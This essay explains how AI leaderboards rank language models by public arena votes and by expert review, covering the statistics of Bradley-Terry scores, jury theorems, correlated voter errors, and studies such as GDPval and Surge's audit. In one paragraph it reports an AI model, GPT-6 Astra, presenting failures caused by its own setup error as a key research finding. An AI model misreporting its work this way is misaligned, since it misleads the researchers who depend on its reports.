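# Public Votes and Expert Review as Measures of AI Model Quality

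## How votes and expert reviews are turned into model rankings

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models from best to worst. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text in reply to a written request, or prompt. The older way to rank them is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. Benchmarks are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, object that benchmarks leave out open-ended requests, that their questions can leak into the models' training text, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write down a single correct answer. In those cases a person has to read and judge the answers.

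People disagree about who should judge AI models' answers. One approach is the arena, a website where anyone can compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. The operators turn the votes into a public ranking. Supporters value the number of voters and the range of their questions. Critics doubt that visitors who cannot tell a correct drug dose from a wrong one should vote on it, and would leave the judging to people with the knowledge and time to check.

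### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt, ending in a vote. On the best-known arena, which belongs to a company also named Arena, visitors write their own prompts on any topic. Software picks two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. A visitor who cannot yet choose may keep talking to the same two models before voting for A or B. Chiang and colleagues describe two further buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for visitors who prefer neither answer. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the site reveals both names after the vote. The next battle uses a new pair.

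Anonymity matters because visitors who know a model's brand may vote for the brand rather than the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors could still ask a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

Most people spend little time on voting. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. So the typical voter asked one question, read two answers and voted. Voters were not asked what they knew about the subject.

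Since March 2026, Arena has also converted 10 per cent of sessions in its ordinary chat mode, where a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates the size of each effect and removes it from the scores. It uses the same technique for style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

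### From a Berkeley project to a company

Chatbot Arena, as the site was first called, began collecting votes in April 2023. Most of its makers were at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked within LMSYS, a research collective that also built Vicuna, an early open chatbot. In September 2024, LMSYS gave the project its own website (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025, the team, then called LMArena, announced that it was starting a company and wrote that staying neutral would be essential to the business. It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users.

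The company sells evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories whose models it ranks. It also lets those laboratories test unreleased models under codenames in battles. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. For the whole platform, which also has leaderboards for images, video, web development and other tasks, Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so voters are a small, self-selected share of users.

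The French government also runs an arena, for French speakers. It follows the same steps, in which users enter a prompt, read two unsigned answers, vote, and then learn which models wrote them. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena has collected more than 250,000 votes since October 2024.

### From votes to scores

A plain percentage of battles won would be a poor basis for a ranking, because models do not all face the same opponents. Winning 60 per cent of battles against weak models may mean less than winning 45 per cent against the best. Arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength number and derives from two such numbers the chance that one beats the other:

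P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

The 400 comes from chess ratings and only sets the scale. A model's arena score is its strength on this scale. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, the formula becomes 1/1.1, and A should win 91 per cent of the time, or odds of ten to one. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.562, and A's chance of winning is 64 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo led Claude 2.1 by almost exactly 100 points in December 2023. A lead of 2 points gives a 50.3 per cent chance. The top two models for web development, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, were 2 points apart at the end of November 2026. With a gap that small, it would take hundreds of battles for the higher-scoring model's expected lead to reach even two wins.

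Differences at the top of the text table are not much bigger. The first and tenth models were 26 points apart in November 2026, so the first should win about 54 of every 100 battles against the tenth.

A computer estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. If two models had met only each other and A had won 64 battles out of 100, the best fit would put A 100 points above B. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The votes also allow indirect comparisons among the hundreds of models. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76 per cent of the time, even if A and C have never met. Real preferences may not fit the formula exactly, so Chiang and colleagues compute their error margins with a method that remains valid when the fit is imperfect. They also showed closely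 matched pairs more often, because extra votes are most informative there, and weighted each vote to offset the uneven sampling.

In its first months, before it adopted the Bradley-Terry model, Chatbot Arena used running Elo updates, the rating system of competitive chess. News reports still call its scores Elo ratings. Under Elo, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. If two players have equal ratings, the winner might gain eight points and the loser lose eight. A setting called K controls how many points change hands, and a large K lets recent games outweigh old ones. That suits chess, because players improve with practice and decline with age. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of its battles should not affect its score.

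In a blog post also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS explained why it switched from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model. The Elo scores were so unstable that the team was already shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders and combining the results, which steadied the scores but produced error margins that were too wide. The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to all the votes at once. After the switch, the ranking hardly changed, and the error margins became more accurate.

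LMSYS had to make one correction because its rankings depend on models staying the same. It had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer 1152, a gap at which the older version would be expected to win 57 per cent of battles between the two. LMSYS was cautious about interpreting the gap, because the voters might have changed in the meantime and the older version had never faced the models that arrived after July.

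### What a tie looks like

Every score has an error margin, which gives the range where the true score plausibly lies. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology news site, lists the margins for the last week of November 2026. Two Google models led the text leaderboard: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 ±10, from 4,255 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 ±5, from 28,856 votes. Carbon's true score may therefore be between 1517 and 1537, and Argon's between 1515 and 1525. Most of Argon's range lies inside Carbon's, so it is unclear from the votes which model is ahead. If the seven-point gap is real, Carbon would beat Argon in 51 battles out of 100.

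Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole score range lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. By the margins in IT之家's table, Carbon and Argon both have a spread of 1 to 4, and the models in third and fourth place, both at 1512, could also be first.

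Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their score ranges do not. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place with a score of 1507 ±6, reaches 1513 at most, which is below the bottom of Carbon's range. But its best possible rank is 3 and Carbon's worst is 4, so Arena counts the two as tied.

### How experts produce a ranking

Expert review has no central website or standard formula. In the form closest to an arena, professionals compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. For example, several tax advisers might each receive a client's question with two unsigned answers, look up the provisions that the answers cite, and record which answer they would rather send. Each choice counts as a win for one model and a loss for the other, as in an arena, so a researcher can fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results or, if there are only a few models, report how often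 each one won.

Rubric scoring marks each answer on its own, without comparing it to another model's. Before anyone sees an answer, experts write down what a good one must contain and how many points each item is worth. For a hospital discharge letter, they might give four points for the right drugs and doses, three for the follow-up appointments, two for a warning about symptoms that should bring the patient back, and one for plain wording. Reviewers mark each letter against this list, and a model's average mark over many letters determines its rank. The items and weights reflect the experts' judgement about quality, and another group of doctors might have given the warning the most points.

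A rubric can show that every response is poor. If the best of five letters earns four points out of ten, the reviewers know that none of them is fit to send. Arena scores can't show this because Bradley-Terry scores measure only the differences between models. Adding 100 points to every model's score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the table would look the same whether the models were all excellent or all poor.

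In a panel ranking, each member orders a full set of answers from best to worst. Ranking five answers gives ten pairwise comparisons, so three reviewers produce thirty comparisons from only fifteen readings. The organiser can average the ranks or ask the panel to talk until it agrees. Averaging hides disagreement, because an answer that one reviewer ranks first and two rank fourth gets the same average as an answer that all three rank third. Discussion reveals such disagreements, but the most senior member may then decide the result.

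### What the judge knows and how the judge works

Arguments about experts and crowds often fail to separate what judges know from the conditions they work under. A cardiologist might open an arena over lunch, skim two answers about beta blockers and vote for one. They would know the subject, but they would spend only a minute on the answers, look nothing up and face no consequences for a mistake. If a hospital asked the same cardiologist to decide which model its staff may use, they would probably check the doses against the current guideline first.

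A crowd vote is a quick preference from a self-selected or recruited person who needs no knowledge of the subject. An expert vote, such as a cardiologist's click on a medical answer, is a quick preference from someone trained in the subject who need not check the answer. An expert review is a judgement by someone trained in the subject who has the time and the duty to check the work.

The distinction between public voters and expert reviewers is less clear in practice. Arena's visitors include researchers and developers, so some of its votes come from people who know the subject. Untrained people can also check quite a lot if they have a few hours, for instance by running a piece of code or finding out whether a cited court case exists. When experts and crowds disagree, the cause could therefore be the experts' training or the time they had, and researchers can't determine which from a study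 that gives its experts more time than its crowd.

Leaderboard labels can further blur the distinction between public votes and expert review. Arena offers "Expert" and "Occupational" filters, and in November 2025 the expert version of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) drew on 209,178 votes for 213 models. These filters select which battles to count, but the votes are still quick preferences, and nobody was required to check the answers.

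### Reliability and validity

A ranking is reliable if repeating the measurement would give the same order, and valid if it measures the quality that readers take it to measure. If a librarian ranks ten tax guides by weight, the ranking is highly reliable, because weighing them again tomorrow or having a colleague weigh them would give the same order. But it doesn't show which guide gives the soundest tax advice.

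A leaderboard's error margins measure only how reliable its scores are. The margins narrow as a model receives more votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's margin is ±10 with 4,255 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6's is ±3 with 84,109. But if a large share of voters err in the same direction, more votes will narrow the margin without correcting the score.

Whether an arena ranking is valid depends on what the reader uses it to measure. Arena heads its text table with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The table is valid almost by definition as a record of which answers the site's visitors prefer, but reading it as a ranking of factual accuracy requires separate evidence. Termignon and colleagues write that the French leaderboard reflects users' preferences rather than performance on particular tasks, that it depends on who takes part and what they ask, and that its positions are "indicative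 rather than definitive".

Expert review can fail in the opposite way, by measuring the right quality inconsistently. Two equally careful specialists may each spend a day on the same six answers and still rank them differently.

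## The case for ranking models by public vote

The case for arenas begins with requests that have no answer key. If someone asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, the person who has to read it aloud is the best judge of the result. A specialist who prefers a different draft has not found a mistake in the one that person chose. For requests like this, a vote comes close to being the quality a leaderboard is supposed to measure. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Several of them also ran Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 with a slide that gave "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure.

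Zheng and colleagues give an example of what benchmarks can miss. They gave two models a multiple-choice question about the US central bank buying bonds, then asked for three examples of how the purchases would affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, gave three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The model with the higher benchmark score can even give worse replies to open-ended questions. LLaMA-13B beat a smaller Vicuna by 47.0 to 37.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but GPT-4 graded its open-ended replies at 2.61 out of 10 and the smaller Vicuna's at 5.95.

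Vicuna-13B's answer about the bonds also contains an error. According to the answer, mortgage rates rise when the central bank buys bonds, but such purchases normally lower them. GPT-4, acting as judge, called the answer accurate. A voter who missed the error would still be right that Vicuna's answer was the more useful of the two, but a bank choosing a model to advise borrowers would want to know about the error.

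Arena visitors bring their own questions, which makes it hard for developers to train a model on the answers in advance. For the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper, LMSYS used software to sort the prompts into 600 topic clusters, the largest of which held only 1 per cent of the prompts. Some topics separated models much better than others. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, on 97 per cent of a small sample of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53 per cent of those about films. The French arena offers ready-made prompts, but Termignon and colleagues report that people use them for fewer than 6 per cent of queries. Its users get no pay or badges for voting, so most presumably have some interest in the answers.

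These users aren't a cross-section of the public, though. LMSYS expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and the French arena is popular in schools and universities. LMArena, which earns its money from users' contributions, also makes an argument from fairness. It says that because preferences are subjective and diverse, "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress".

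### How a crowd can be more accurate than its members

Many arena prompts do have right and wrong answers, and the argument from preference is weaker for those. Supporters can instead cite the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and the chances must be independent, so that one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

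If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 3 judges is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time gives about 61 heads in 101 tosses on average, and rarely gives fewer than 51. But the theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, so a single judge would be more reliable.

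Judges needn't all be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews later versions of the theorem, in which a very large crowd still gets the right answer if its members are right more than half the time on average. For example, if 21 judges are right 90 per cent of the time and 80 others guess, the majority is right about 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that an arena can do well with only a few specialists among its visitors, although the 21 would almost never be wrong by themselves, so adding the guessers made the result less reliable. Critics of arenas would rather ask only the 21, but they would first have to identify them, and arenas don't ask voters what they know.

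An arena also differs from a jury because its voters are not all judging the same case. Each battle usually has one voter and its own prompt, and the ranking combines votes from thousands of battles. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to 60 per cent of prompts, and voters recognise the better answer 75 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote it. A then wins 55 per cent of battles (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). This understates A's lead, but with 10,000 votes chance is very unlikely to put B first. Voters can therefore be wrong in a quarter of battles without changing the order of the models, provided they are equally likely to miss either model's better answers.

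Now suppose B writes more confidently, so that voters recognise the better answer 85 per cent of the time when it is B's but only 60 per cent of the time when it is A's. Voters are still right in 70 per cent of battles, but A wins only 42 per cent of all battles (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15), and with enough votes B ranks first.

### When voters make the same mistake

This is why critics attack Condorcet's premise of independence, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes as perhaps the hardest of his assumptions to relax. Arenas do protect one kind of independence, because voters see neither the models' names nor each other's votes before choosing, so they have nobody to follow. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, discuss what happens when voters do have someone to follow. Each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability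 and otherwise uses their own judgement, which is right with probability p. A huge crowd is then sure to be right only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six for p = 0.6. If voters copy more often than that, a mistaken leader makes the majority wrong too.

People who never meet can still make the same mistake because they see the same evidence. If an answer about a rash gives the wrong diagnosis in fluent medical prose, a hundred people reading it separately may believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, secret voting stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't remove their common causes.

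A formula shows how much this matters. Let n judges each estimate some quantity, for instance how much better one model is than another. Call the variance of a single judge's error s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average is then

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the n errors. The judges' individual variances contribute ns², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges adds rs². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average. As n grows, the term (1 − r)/n approaches zero, but r does not change. With r = 0.1, the variance cannot fall below 0.1s². The average of ten independent judges has that same variance, so a crowd with this correlation cannot be more accurate than those ten, however large it is.

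The table gives the number of independent judges that a crowd is worth.

| Judges in the crowd | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for information sources in general. However, Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that with a suitable voting rule, a crowd with correlated votes still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the crowd grows. An arena might meet that condition if new voters bring different questions and blind spots, but it won't if they are all swayed by fluent prose.

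Varied prompts help here. An arena normally shows the wrong diagnosis to only one person, and the next battle is about something else, so errors specific to one prompt can cancel across prompts. Voters' trust in a model's confident tone cannot cancel this way, because it recurs from one prompt to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reaches a similar conclusion about juries. Under its more realistic premises, a larger jury is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, at roughly the share of cases in which the jurors' shared evidence points to the right answer.

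All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the wording of a question can determine whether there is one. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to express a preference, while the question of whether membership is better for the country seems to have a true answer. Arena votes don't separate the two. One visitor may choose A because it is correct and another because it is funnier, and both votes count the same.

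### Checking the voters against fact-checkers

As evidence that arena voters judge well, supporters can point to crowds that forecast sports results well and to the correlation between arena scores and capability benchmarks. LMSYS ran a more direct test for the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper by having other people check the answers that voters had judged. It randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them or how the visitor had voted. LMSYS told them to check the facts carefully, using a search engine and other sources, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle. LMSYS calls them experts, though they contributed care and time more than specialist training in the subjects visitors had asked about.

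The table gives the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges chose the same winner.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd and expert 1 | Crowd and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts without a single right answer. It estimated that the crowd agreed with the experts 5 to 10 points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and attributed most of that gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The estimate is fair as an average, but the gap differed greatly between the two pairings. It was about 15 points against Llama-2-13B and about one point against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than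 with the first expert.

The agreement rates are rather weak evidence that a visitor can spot the better answer in a particular battle, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors chose it 81.2 per cent of the time and the first expert 89.4 per cent. Leaving ties aside, two judges who chose it at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75 per cent of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The crowd and the first expert actually agreed 72.8 per cent of the time. The crowd did better in the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreeing with the two experts 74 and 83 per cent of the time, where the same rough calculation predicts 67 and 71. But the two experts agreed with each other only 79 per cent of the time, where the calculation predicts 76.

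These figures are better evidence about the ranking. Visitors and both experts put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of both opponents, though visitors gave it a smaller lead. Against Llama-2-13B, its 81 per cent win rate among visitors corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on the arena scale, and the experts' 87 and 89 per cent to leads of about 330 and 370. Careless but unbiased voters would produce this pattern, like the voters who reduced model A's 60 per cent to 55. But these models are so unequal that it would have been surprising if visitors had got their order wrong. The leading models on Arena's current text table are far closer together, so a much smaller bias could change their order.

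The study also covers models from 2023. As models improve, their remaining errors probably become harder to notice in a minute, so visitors and fact-checkers might agree less often about answers from today's models.

The study by Zheng and colleagues gives a better idea of how much agreement to expect between judges. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers of six models. These judges cast about 3,000 votes. When two judges both picked a winner, they agreed 81 per cent of the time on the first part of a question and 82 per cent on the second, against 50 per cent for random choice. With ties included, the rates fell to 63 and 67 per cent, against 33 per cent for random choice. A visitor who agrees with a skilled judge four times out of five is therefore doing about as well as another skilled judge.

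Many of these votes were not firm. When a judge disagreed with GPT-4 about which answer was better, Zheng and colleagues showed the judge GPT-4's verdict. The judges found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. GPT-4 and the human judges also agreed more often when the models differed more in strength, from about 70 per cent of the time for the most closely matched models to nearly always for the most unequal ones.

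### Rising standards and steady comparisons

Another problem with a public ranking that runs for years is that the voters may change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) started from the common complaint that some chatbot has got worse. Sometimes it has, because companies update models without changing their names. To exclude such updates, they took Chatbot Arena's public voting record from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only the battles between two fixed models, such as dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. They compared each pair's results over time, so any trend must come from the voters, their prompts or the running of the site.

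Voters became harder to please over time. They chose "Both are bad" in 17.1 per cent of all votes, and for any given pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when Chatbot Arena had far more traffic, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

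Chen and colleagues tested the obvious explanations. The record contains no prompt text, but it includes labels for language, subject and difficulty, and controlling for these only lowered the trend to 1.63 points. On easy English prompts with a single question, it was 1.30 points. The trend appeared for both company and open models, and both between and across changes to the site's design. The arrival of fussier voters did not fully explain it, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 whom the record covers for at least a month. The record identifies voters by network address, so some of them may be households or offices. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month.

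By the ratings, a typical model of August 2024 should score about 78 per cent against a typical model of May 2023. Yet across all battles the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 per cent in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last. Voters' expectations apparently rose about as fast as the models improved. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised the bar for an acceptable answer or read more closely and noticed more flaws.

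The choice between two answers was much steadier. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and in 2024 the monthly trend in this share was 0.00 points. Over those seven and a half months, the uncertainty in the share's change was about 2 points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The share was less steady in 2023. It fell by up to 9.4 points during the first months, when votes were few, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level.

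Comparisons hold up better than ratings when voters become harder to please. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves a 6 and the other a 7. The second answer wins if the voter accepts anything above 5, and it still wins if the bar rises to 6.5. If the bar rises above 7, the vote changes to "both are bad", but it does not go to the weaker answer. With marks out of ten, a model rated in 2023 could outscore an equally good model rated by pickier people in 2024. Rubric scores might drift in the same way if reviewers become stricter about what earns a point.

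Much of the drift in ratings can be corrected. Seventeen of the 18 most-judged fixed models seemed to get worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues measured the monthly drift on other models' battles and subtracted it, the average decline fell to 0.19 points. But to make this correction, a site has to keep some old models in its battles as a reference.

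Rising standards can also affect arena scores if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side, as it does in the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 64 votes in 100 are decisive, it leads by about 75 points. If only 50 are decisive, it leads by about 58. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them narrows without either model changing.

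None of this shows that the ranking is valid. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model in each pair by its Bradley-Terry rating, which is calculated from the same public's votes. The flat trend shows that visitors in August 2024 preferred much the same models as visitors in January. It could have been just as flat if visitors had always chosen the longer answer. To find out whether the stronger model is also more accurate, someone has to check its answers.

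## The case for expert review

Supporters of expert review point to mistakes that only a careful reader finds. A legal memo may cite a real case for something the court never decided, or a discharge letter may give a child the adult dose. People mostly ask a model legal or medical questions because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. If they miss a mistake when they vote, it doesn't lower the model's score.

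Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a mistake in a pilot experiment it had given GPT-6 Astra to run on other models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have looked like an ordinary result to someone who read only the write-up, and finding the mistake took a reader who knew how such experiments go wrong.

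Serious mistakes have little effect on an arena score if voters rarely notice them. Suppose two models write equally well, but A makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of its medical answers and B in 15 per cent. Voters reject an answer if they notice a mistake in it, and otherwise choose at random. If they notice every mistake, A wins 55 per cent of battles and leads by about 35 points. If they notice one mistake in ten, A wins 50.5 per cent and leads by about 3 points, which is less than the margin of error for Gemini 4 Argon's score after 28,856 votes. In that case, B would take the lead if smoother prose won it one more battle in every hundred.

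Mistakes seem to be getting subtler as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, finds that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. If so, looking up citations will catch fewer mistakes than it used to, and reviewers will depend more on judgement from doing the work themselves.

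### Surge AI's audit and its rival leaderboard

Surge AI bluntly compares arenas to a medical system that picks its doctors by popular vote after two seconds of listening. In its view, visitors skim two answers and click on the more impressive one. Nobody pays them to be careful, and nobody removes those who keep missing false statements. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to train their models to impress. Surge earns its money by selling AI developers answers and grades from people with specialist knowledge, so it stands to gain if they stop trusting arena votes.

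Surge reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one battle, voters chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In another, they chose an answer that put a line of Dorothy's in the wrong scene of *The Wizard of Oz*. Judges could catch both errors without special training, using a calculator and a copy of the film, so the examples support giving judges more time at least as much as they support hiring specialists.

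Surge's 52 per cent disagreement rate is surprisingly high, since two people who chose between the answers by tossing coins would disagree only half the time. LMSYS found much less disagreement in 2024, when the Berkeley students who checked facts agreed with visitors in 73 to 83 per cent of battles. The way Surge picked its votes might explain much of the difference. Closely matched models produce more disagreement than the unequal pairs in the Berkeley test, and votes that already looked odd would produce even more. Surge doesn't say how it sampled the 500 votes, how many reviewers it used, how often they agreed with one another, or whether they could see which answer had won. A reviewer who is looking for bad votes and knows how each visitor voted may well find more of them.

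Even careful judges would disagree about some battles, as the two Berkeley fact-checkers did. A better audit would draw 500 battles at random, hide the votes, and have two people judge each battle separately. The Berkeley students usually needed no more than five minutes per battle. At five minutes each, the audit would take about 83 hours of work. Until someone does this, Surge's figure is good evidence that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

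Arena's main defence against showy answers is style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting. Surge dismisses such corrections as an attempt to get rigorous results from bad data. It has a point about factual errors, since this adjustment can't separate a correct dose from a wrong one. Surge's claim that visitors vote in order to get free access to the best models is weaker. Arena's own totals imply that people hold eight or nine conversations for every vote they cast, so they evidently get that access without voting most of the time.

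In 2026 Surge launched its own leaderboard, Antidote, where people grade answers in their own fields. The prompts come from problems the raters have faced, such as a bug that had them stuck or a decision where a mistake would have had serious consequences. Raters often know how things turned out, so they can tell which advice would have worked. They may spend hours on one response, running the code and opening the citations. One prompt asked how to repair dopamine receptors, and a model gave a long, orderly answer with links to medical papers after every claim. Raters trained in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the links and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. A reader who checked only that a link led to a real paper might have thought the claim was supported.

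Surge intends Antidote to find the answer that a user would still be glad of a month later. That is a sensible aim, and Surge could test it by asking users after a month, but its announcement doesn't report any such follow-up, the number of raters or their agreement rate. The first edition covers everyday use, with medicine, law and engineering to come, so a hospital can't yet use it to choose a model.

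### GDPval: professionals judge professional work

OpenAI has described its own expert review much more fully. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, to turn work they had done into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a slide deck or spreadsheet. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours, and some take weeks. At least three reviewers, and five on average, read each task before it was included.

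OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for grading, five from each occupation. Other members of the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their rankings. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it, while an arena visitor would probably vote in less time than it takes to read one of the attached files.

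GDPval always compares a model's work with a human professional's, so its scores measure how close models come to professional quality, which arena scores do not. A model that wins half the time is about as good as a professional at these tasks. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

The grading was not perfectly blind. Claude tended to write in the first person, OpenAI's models often used dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its own name, so some graders may have guessed which model they were reading. Even with nearly two hours available, the professional graders considered appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first mainly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. The graders may have been right to consider appearance, since someone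 has to present those slides to a client.

Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of the ratings were worse than that, including about 3 per cent for work that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. A win-or-lose comparison counts a dangerous error and a dull layout equally as one loss, whether the judge is an expert or a member of the public, so an organisation that worries about rare disasters has to ask about them separately.

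Models have improved a great deal since then. On the public GDPval tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon met 88.1 per cent of the requirements that experts had written, weighted by importance, according to Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*. This figure isn't comparable with the 47.6 per cent from 2025, because an AI grader marked each piece of work against the requirements without comparing it to a professional's. A report that meets 88 per cent of the requirements could be better or worse than a professional's, depending on how many the professional's meets.

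### Equal on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

A test by Epoch AI shows what hand grading can add to automatic marking. It grew out of Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which a researcher proposed regularly checking how well AI does real tasks from a job. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model got roughly the briefing a new employee would get, its own workspace and one unaided attempt (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

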